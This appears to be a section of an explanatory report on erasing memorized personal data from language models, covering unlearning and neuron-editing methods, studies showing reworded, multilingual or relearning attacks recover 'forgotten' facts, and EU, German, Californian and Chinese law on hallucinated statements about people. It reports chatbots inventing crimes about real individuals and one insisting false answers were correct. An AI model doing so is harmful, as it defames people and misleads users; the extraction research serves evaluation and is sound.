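Fine-tuning can change weights throughout the network, but a different prompt can often still retrieve the memorized text. Huang and colleagues found this after unlearning with gradient ascent, when they slightly shifted the start or end of a prompt. Prompting in another language can also retrieve memorized information. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B facts in English, Chinese and Russian, after which the model scored 97 out of 100 on questions in both English and Chinese. Unlearning the facts in English lowered the English score by 93 points but the Chinese score by only 9.

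Unlearning can also affect behaviour unrelated to the record. In an October 2026 talk covered in RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, the computer scientist Ivan Habernal warned that unlearning may change aspects of a model's safety.

### Editing the neurons behind a passage

If a few neurons produced Batkin's number, a developer could change only those neurons. An early method of this kind, DEPN (2023), searched for the "privacy neurons" that contributed most to a private detail and set their activity to zero. But Chang and colleagues later showed that removing the neurons behind one memorized passage also harmed recall of other memorized passages.

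Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, try to limit this damage. A neuron's output vector $\mathbf{v}$ can raise the scores of several unrelated tokens, and zeroing the neuron removes all of these contributions. The researchers instead leave its activity unchanged and edit the vector:

$$\mathbf{v}'=\mathbf{v}+\frac{\Delta-\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|^2}\,\mathbf{u}$$

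Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction that raises a chosen token's score, and $\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{v}$ is how strongly the neuron raises it. The edit sets that strength to a new value $\Delta$ with the smallest possible change to $\mathbf{v}$. The chosen token can be the memorized one, which the edit suppresses, or a substitute, which it promotes.

In the first version of the paper, the researchers collected 6,831 passages from the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model, and edited at most 5 or 10 neurons in each of up to five layers. The most aggressive setting, which promoted the token that ends a text, suppressed up to 87.9% of the passages. With five neurons per layer, it suppressed 85.7%, compared with 31.3% when the researchers zeroed the same neurons. No edit to MLP neurons worked on about 14% of the passages, but switching off the attention heads that contributed most suppressed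 60% to 64% of these.

These figures overstate how much memorized text the method removed. To collect the passages, the researchers gave the model the correct preceding text at every step, so it did not have to recite anything by itself. An edit then counted as successful if it changed the model's output enough, whether or not the original output matched the training text. For the revised version, the researchers kept only the 634 passages that the model really reproduced, about 9% of the original set. They also edited several positions in each passage and tested 21 outputs per passage instead of one. This table compares their method with REVS, a 2025 method that lowers the rank of sensitive tokens:

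| Method | Still recoverable with greedy decoding | Still recoverable in 21 outputs | Damage to the same tokens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 edits per passage | 14.5% | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| Up to 20 edits per passage | 1.1% | 2.1% | 53.3% |
| REVS (about 376 edits) | 12.6% | 32.0% | 4.1% |

REVS looks slightly better than the five-edit version under greedy decoding and clearly worse when the test includes other ways of sampling. The last column gives the share of other contexts in which the model stopped predicting an edited token correctly. Such losses could be a serious problem for phone numbers, because the edited tokens would be digits, which the model has to predict in many other contexts. The study used passages from books and web pages, so it didn't measure the effect of removing phone numbers.

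The new method lost its advantage on the other three models, OLMo-1B, SmolLM-360M and Llama 2 7B, where REVS left fewer passages recoverable. The new method's success also depended on the token. In one test, all 28 passages whose tokens responded least to the edit stayed recoverable, compared with 43% of the 256 whose tokens responded well.

A company that receives many deletion requests would have to keep every edit. After 50 passages, with up to five edits each, perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 1.3 from 16.6. After 100 passages, it had risen by 53 on average, and accuracy on a set of factual questions had fallen by 15 points. The increase in perplexity ranged from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order in which the researchers edited the same 100 passages. REVS was much more stable, with an average rise of 2.1, but it left 26% of the 100 passages recoverable, compared with 3.7% for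 the first method.

The developer also needs to know the exact text to suppress. Hakimi and colleagues did not test whether a model could still express the same information in other words, and they state that their results do not show the information is gone from the weights.

### Suppressing features and circuits

Developers can also intervene while the model runs. They might find a sparse autoencoder feature that is active before phone numbers, and remove its direction from the residual stream whenever it appears. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the model outputs the numbers again when someone runs it without the intervention. PISCES, another 2025 method, avoids this by removing such features from the weights.

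Either way, removal works only if the model uses the feature to produce the detail. Lee and colleagues found only one convincing case among the 36 they tested on artificial medical notes. The circuits that Lasy and colleagues identified could interrupt recitation of many kinds of memorized text, so they would be of little use for deleting one person's record.

Hakimi and colleagues also tried subtracting a general "memorization" direction from the residual stream. In their first experiment, this suppressed 73.3% of the passages, about as many as their recommended edit did. But the subtraction applies to every input, and it raised perplexity on ordinary text by a median of 0.90, compared with a median of 0.13 for the edit.

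### Filtering outputs

A filter checks text as the model generates it and blocks sequences on a list. In a version that Daphne Ippolito and others published in 2023, the list covers the model's training data, and the model must choose another token whenever it is about to complete a matching sequence. They warn in the paper's title that preventing verbatim output "gives a false sense of privacy". A filter that looks for "555-0142" can miss the same digits with a space in the middle or spelled out as words.

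Filtering doesn't change the model, so it offers no protection once a developer releases the weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. To block Batkin's number, the developer also has to keep a record of it, at least in scrambled form. But a filter can stop the number from appearing even when the chatbot finds it through a web search or in a document that a user has pasted in, which no change to the weights can do.

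### Whether the data is hidden or erased

A model has erased a record if its weights no longer depend on that record, as though the developer had retrained the model without it. If the weights still contain the record but the model no longer outputs it under ordinary questioning, the record is only hidden. This difference matters to anyone relying on a right to erasure. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* describes a fundamental mismatch between what unlearning methods do and what people hope they can do for law and policy.

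Most tests of whether a model has forgotten data examine only its output. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) show how misleading that can be in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then used four fine-tuning methods to make it forget two of those authors. The standard score, forget quality, compares the model's behaviour with that of a model never trained on the forgotten authors. In TOFU, the score is the p-value of a statistical test, so a score near 1 means that the test found no difference between the models. With only 40 questions about the two authors, the test could easily miss a difference.

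The researchers then had another language model write eight kinds of adversarial prompt for each question and revise the ones that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO (a simpler NPO) | 0.999 | 74.7% |
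| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |

The highest figure, 84.3%, is RMU's average over the 40 questions and eight kinds of prompt. RMU also had the lowest forget quality, so it already ranked last on the standard test. The other three results are more worrying, because models treated with those methods passed the standard test but still produced nearly as many answers as the original model.

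The recovery rates are less certain than they look. A person who checked ten of the replies disagreed with the automatic scoring on three. Two replies counted as recoveries were plausible but false, and one real leak scored just below the cutoff. The study compares the four methods with the model before unlearning. Running the same prompts on a model not trained on data about the two authors would also help, since any "recoveries" there would have to be guesses or scoring errors.

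Gupta and colleagues also asked the questions in seven other languages, without adversarial wording, and only 2.95% of the answers revealed the facts, as judged by a simpler measure of word overlap. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because the model had learned the facts in English and may never have been able to give them in Arabic or Japanese. Before any unlearning, the Qwen model in the multilingual study scored only 7 out of 100 in Turkish, a language in which it had not learned the facts.

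Removed information can also be recovered indirectly. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered more of it than direct questions did. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that related knowledge can let a model infer a fact that seems to have been removed. For example, a model that no longer gives Batkin's workplace when asked might still infer it from the address of his practice.

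Researchers can examine a model's probabilities instead of relying on what it writes. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* for public models that other groups had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Some of these models did little better than chance when they had to choose an answer by letter, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the work. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities of the full answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

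They also looked for the mechanism. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggered changes that disrupted the rest of the computation. In others, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers before later layers suppressed it. For a few models, returning a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some correct answers rank first again. This is strong evidence that the knowledge was only hidden, although ranking first among four answers is much easier than ranking first among 10,000 possible phone number endings.

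A relearning test goes further by training the model again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) split the facts a model was supposed to have forgotten into two groups, fine-tuned the model on one group and tested it on the other. If a developer had removed the phone numbers of a hundred dentists, for example, training the model on eighty of them should not help it produce the other twenty unless those twenty were still in its weights. 新智元 reports that accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

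*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained models again on the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. Any model can learn facts it is taught, so the test is whether it learns them faster than a model that never saw them. Models that had undergone gradient ascent, NPO or training on "I don't know" answers recovered rapidly. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as retraining from scratch. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that the methods with the best results before relearning tended to allow the most recovery afterwards. In Zephyr-7B, RMU had cut accuracy to nearly chance, and relearning raised it by 28 percentage points.

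A model could pass all these tests and still retain the record, which another prompt or more training might recover. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppression from real forgetting.

### What a model says after removal

Some unlearning methods leave a model unable to answer at all. 王 describes a model that, after an existing method was applied, answered a question about where someone lived by repeating a single word. It gave the same word when asked about the hair colour in a photograph. This model would score very well on a test that only counts leaks. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a model gave nonsensical answers about postcodes and scored 100% for forgetting, but the researchers could still recover postcodes from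 the probabilities behind its answers.

A refusal is more useful to the person asking, but it doesn't show that the fact has been removed from the model. Users may also guess that someone asked for removal if, for example, a chatbot readily discusses every dentist in town except Batkin.

The model may also invent an answer. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft Research trained Llama 2 7B to forget the Harry Potter books and found that it made up answers about them. They attributed this to the original model, which often did the same when asked about things it didn't know. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap got a similar result by disabling neurons that helped Llama 3.1 8B recall facts. 新智元 reports that for 15 of 18 facts, it took between 44 and 273 neurons to remove the answer. After they intervened on the neurons behind the model's recall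 of who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez.

The equivalent for Batkin would be a wrong phone number with the right area code, because the model would still associate him with his town. Some methods encourage such answers. AltPO rewards plausible alternatives to the true answer. The setting that Hakimi and colleagues recommended in their first version replaces the memorized token with the model's second most likely one, which in a phone number would probably be another digit. The result could be a stranger's number, or one close enough to Batkin's to reveal most of its digits.

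Researchers have hardly measured how often models hallucinate after unlearning. Two of the ten answers that Gupta and colleagues checked were false, which shows that it happens. But they chose those ten to cover different methods and kinds of reply, so the result can't be used to estimate a rate. A better experiment would ask the same questions of an unlearned model and a model that never saw the data, then sort the answers into correct, false, vague and refused. Forget quality can't replace this experiment, because a model scores well on it by behaving like one that never saw the record, and such a model may also guess.

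## How data protection law treats memorized and invented personal data

If Michael Batkin lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles him to have inaccurate personal data about him corrected and, in many cases, to have personal data erased. The duty falls on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A business directory can comply by editing or deleting his entry, but a chatbot developer has no such entry. European lawyers disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data, and about whether a false statement that a chatbot makes up about him is personal data.

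### Whether weights contain personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Information is anonymous, and outside the GDPR, only if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper concluding that large language models do not store personal data. Training breaks names and numbers into tokens and turns the relationships between them into weights, so no single token or weight points to a person the way an IP address can. The authority added that a chatbot can output a correct personal detail without having stored it, and that extraction attacks may take too much effort to count as a means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone. On this view, a company that only stores a model is not processing Batkin's data, and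 he can't demand that anyone erase his number from the weights. He would still have rights over the chatbot's inputs and outputs, and the developer would still need a legal basis for training on his listing.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different view five months later. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. The EDPB told national authorities to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data contains any.

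The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said that models designed to provide personal data from their training cannot be considered anonymous. Its examples are a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to mimic them, and a model designed to answer questions about specific people with details from its training data. A general chatbot that readily answers questions about senators comes close to the second example, but the EDPB did not say whether such a chatbot would fall into this category.

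Research on how models recall facts supports parts of both positions. Hamburg's argument about tokens is weak, because a model can combine the fragments of a name and retrieve what it associates with the whole name. Its argument about outputs is stronger, since clues in the prompt could explain most of the email addresses that Luo, Chen and colleagues recovered. But guessing can't explain the recovery of largely random details from the *Hubble* models. At least some models store information about particular people, so Hamburg's conclusion is too general.

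### What a developer would have to show

Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant probability that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and an insignificant probability that queries could produce such data, whether or not the user intended it. Both probabilities must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning any person the data is about. A model that output Batkin's number and nobody else's would therefore fail, even if the average probability across people were low.

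The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". It cites the Court of Justice's 2016 judgment in *Breyer*, under which a risk is insignificant if identifying the person is illegal or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Extraction has sometimes been cheap, as the $200 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. The *Breyer* wording fits accidental disclosure less well, because accidental disclosure takes no effort. A tiny chance per answer adds up over many users, so authorities could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they assess the chance for one answer or across all users.

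Authorities should consider how the developer selected and filtered its training data, which training methods it used, how it tested the model and what it documented. The EDPB treats none of this as conclusive, and warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo supports this warning, because the model had looked much safer when given ordinary prompts.

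Differential privacy, which the EDPB names as an example of a suitable method, would be the strongest evidence because its guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. An authority would need to know the value of epsilon, what counted as one record and whether the developer had removed duplicates, since even a strict guarantee gives little protection to a number that appears in forty records.

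The EDPB also suggests documenting the ratio of training data to parameters. This is weaker evidence, because a model too small to store its whole training set can still memorize the parts that repeat.

Output filters can help with only part of the test. The EDPB says they may make personal data harder to obtain through queries but may not affect extraction by someone with direct access to the model. It also allows authorities to expect different levels of testing for a public model and one available only to a company's employees. A developer that releases its model's weights would therefore probably need stronger evidence than one that keeps them on its own servers.

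If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the measures worked, it can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Batkin therefore does not have to extract his own number to prove his case, which he could hardly do without access to the weights or the training data.

The test also covers more than memorization. Authorities should check that a model's outputs do not relate to the people whose data it was trained on. Read literally, the test would cover a correct guess at michael.batkin@gmail.com by a model that trained on his listing but stored nothing about his email address, so proving that the address was only a guess would not settle the legal question.

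Whether a model is anonymous matters most if the developer trained it unlawfully. The EDPB considers that if the developer can show that operating the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that operation, and the earlier breach should not affect it. If personal data remains in the model, the breach may make later use unlawful too. Before deploying the model, another company should check whether the developer trained it unlawfully.

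### Data that is personal for some holders and not others

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name, is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the person. Companies that use other developers' models may now be able to argue that data in those models is not personal data for them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data, under which information would be personal data only for organisations that could identify the person by means they were reasonably likely to use.

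A company that downloads a model without its training data might argue that the weights are anonymous in its hands. This argument would be weak for Batkin's listing, because the memorized text includes his name and the company needs no key to identify him. It would be stronger for something like a patient number, which only the hospital can connect to a person.

### What copyright rulings say about the contents of a model

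Most court decisions on whether a model contains a particular work have come in copyright cases. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. It found that the model behind ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics that had appeared in the chatbot's outputs. That same month, the English High Court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) discusses both rulings and notes that US courts have not yet decided the question.

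They expect US courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They find this unsatisfying as policy but consider it the most likely reading of current law. Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI developers in some of the cases they discuss. Both writers also worked on the study that extracted the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B.

Under copyright law, if a model's weights contain a copy of a book, anyone who downloads them makes another copy, even if the model never outputs a word of it. Similarly, under the GDPR, if the weights contain Batkin's personal data, a company storing them would be processing that data even if nobody ever asked the model about him.

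Researchers disagree about whether extracting text from a model proves that the model contains a copy of it. Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that memorized text is in the model itself, because changing how the model samples its output changes how often the text appears but not what the weights contain. They add that the chance of producing a near-exact copy must be high enough to rule out coincidence. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) counters that a successful reconstruction does not necessarily show that a copy exists in the model.

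The GEMA ruling undermines the broadest version of Hamburg's argument, since the court accepted that a model could contain a text even though its weights hold only numbers. But copyright and data protection set different thresholds. Copyright protects creative expression, so it would not cover the ten digits of a phone number, while the GDPR covers any information about a person. The two also differ in how likely the model must be to produce the material. A passage that a model produces once in 10,000 attempts is not straightforward to extract, so Lemley and Cooper's reading suggests that the model holds no copy of it, but the EDPB might still consider the same chance of producing Batkin's number too high.

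### Whether an invented statement is personal data

In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority about a ChatGPT answer that falsely stated that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison. The answer gave his full name and included details that resembled his real life. In October 2026, Jansen reported in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was now handling the complaint.

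The complaint relies on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires a controller to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data. The principle applies only if the false statement is personal data. A developer could argue that it is not, because the model generated a likely sequence of words rather than retrieving stored information about the man.

The wording of the GDPR makes it difficult to argue that false information about a person is not personal data. The definition of personal data covers any information relating to a person and does not require the information to be true. If false information fell outside the definition, the right to correct inaccurate personal data would apply to almost nothing. The EDPB also assumes that people may obtain inaccurate personal data from a model, and it attributes the inaccuracy to statistical inference.

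However, treating every false sentence that contains a real name as personal data would go too far. On Jansen's account, whether a hallucination is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. A false criminal record given in answer to "Who is Michael Batkin?" would therefore be personal data, but a ghost story written at a user's request, in which Batkin haunts his own dental practice, would not.

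This approach depends on how a reader would understand the answer, not on how the model produced it, so the developer's technical explanation for an error would not decide whether the GDPR applies. A false claim that someone was convicted of a crime would be treated the same whether it came from a strong association with another person or from a guess about an unfamiliar name. That suits a regulator, since researchers can't reliably tell from the output which of the two occurred.

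Developers also argue that chatbots generate text and come with warnings that they make mistakes. An EDPB task force on ChatGPT considered this argument in May 2024 and found that users are likely to take what ChatGPT says about people as accurate. It concluded that warnings help users understand the system but are not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. It did not explain how accurate a chatbot has to be.

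### German courts and responsibility for AI answers

German courts have reached decisions on false AI answers sooner, mostly under national law on reputation or competition. In the most detailed decision, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making a series of false claims about a publishing house and its subsidiary. Google's search engine suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the publisher's name. Searches with both terms produced an AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, which began by confirming that there were signs of fraud. The overview had mixed up the publishers with unrelated companies.

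Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites and should be liable only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement. The system had evaluated the search results, presented them in its own words and structure, and added claims that none of the linked pages contained. The first page it cited did not mention the publishers. Google also controlled the system and could have compared the overview with its sources, but did not, even after the publishers complained.

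The court was also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue. The linked websites had never made the false claims, so an order against those websites would have achieved nothing.

Google's lawyers argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker generally remains liable for a statement even if further research could refute it, and compared users of the overview to people who read only a newspaper's front page. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The EDPB task force reasoned similarly about warnings, although it was applying a different law.

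The Munich court did not apply the GDPR, because the claimants were companies and the GDPR protects only natural persons. It noted that the GDPR generally takes precedence over national law, so a person in the same position might have to rely on the GDPR instead, at least for some claims. The order is interim, and Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

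A later case did involve a person. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an interim order that a court in Aachen granted to a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital. When someone searched for his name together with the German word for a suspension from work, Google's AI Mode stated that he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits. All of this concerned a different former professor. The doctor asked Google to delete the answer on the day he learned of it, but Google refused, and a lawyer's letter had no effect. The court held Google responsible as a *Störer*, the German legal term for someone who interferes with another person's rights.

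In both cases the system was summarizing web pages, so the errors may have come from mixing up documents it had retrieved rather than from its weights. A developer whose chatbot invented a criminal conviction without searching the web would be in a weaker position, because it could not point to a third-party source.

Two other rulings extend responsibility to different kinds of company. In September 2025 a Hamburg court barred xAI from spreading a false statement that its chatbot Grok had posted about the campaign group Campact, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on a beauty clinic's chatbot that had wrongly described two doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the answers as the clinic's own conduct under competition law, so a business can be liable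 for a chatbot it merely deploys. The decision is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

An AI answer does not always count as the provider's own statement. The law firm SKW Schwarz contrasts a ruling that treated one that way with a German trademark decision that found Google had not adopted an AI answer as its own commercial communication merely by displaying brand names in it. The firm considers the two decisions compatible because each court asked whether the answer still looked like a search result or had become an independent statement. An ordinary chatbot reply about Batkin, with no links or list of results, looks much more like an independent statement.

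### Whether anyone can correct or erase data in weights

A court that orders a developer to stop making a false statement doesn't specify how to comply. An earlier noyb complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

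An invented birthday may not be stored anywhere, and if the model gives a different wrong date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Kalai, there is no single false date to remove. The developer could train the model on the right date, but that would add personal data to the weights to fix an error about someone who may not want the model to know their birthday. Training the model to decline such questions seems a better fit with the GDPR, since the accuracy principle allows a controller to erase inaccurate data instead of correcting it. However, it is difficult to get the model to decline reliably when users word the question differently.

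Unlearning is a cheaper way than retraining for a developer to deal with a memorized phone number, but it often only hides the data. The EDPB's test suggests judging whether hiding is enough by what someone could still recover by reasonable means. If reworded questions bring Batkin's number back, hiding it was not enough. If recovery requires retraining the model, the answer may depend on who has the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers could argue that outsiders have no realistic way to retrain the model, but a company that has published them could not.

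Timing also affects Batkin's rights. The EDPB notes that people have a right to object whenever a controller relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not require consent. If Batkin objects before training starts, the developer can leave out his listings, but an objection after training raises the problems of unlearning.

Authorities don't have to demand retraining in every case. The EDPB stresses that their measures should be appropriate, necessary and proportionate, and retraining a large model over one business phone number might not meet that standard. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would write a similar compromise into law for sensitive data, such as health information, that remains in a model. Developers would have to remove the data, but if that took disproportionate effort, they could leave it in the weights and prevent the model from revealing it or using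 it to produce outputs, for example with an effective filter.

### California and China

Under an amendment to California's consumer privacy law, in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. This is closer to the EDPB's position than to Hamburg's because it depends on what a system can output rather than how it stores the information.

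The amendment might still not help someone like Batkin. California's law excludes much information that is lawfully available to the public, which could include a business phone number in a directory. Its right to deletion also covers only information that a business collected from the person, and a developer would probably have collected the listing from someone else's website. The GDPR has no general exception for public information, so it protects him more in this respect.

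A Chinese court has been more lenient than the German courts towards developers whose chatbots invent statements. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* describes a student who received false information about a university campus from a chatbot. When the student corrected it, the chatbot replied that the information was right and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the student's claim, holding that the promise did not bind the company and that the company was liable only if at fault. The company had warned users about the chatbot's limits and taken steps to reduce hallucinations, and the student had suffered no actual harm. A chatbot's false claim that someone had been convicted of murder would be a harder test of this approach, because the harm to that person would be much easier to prove.
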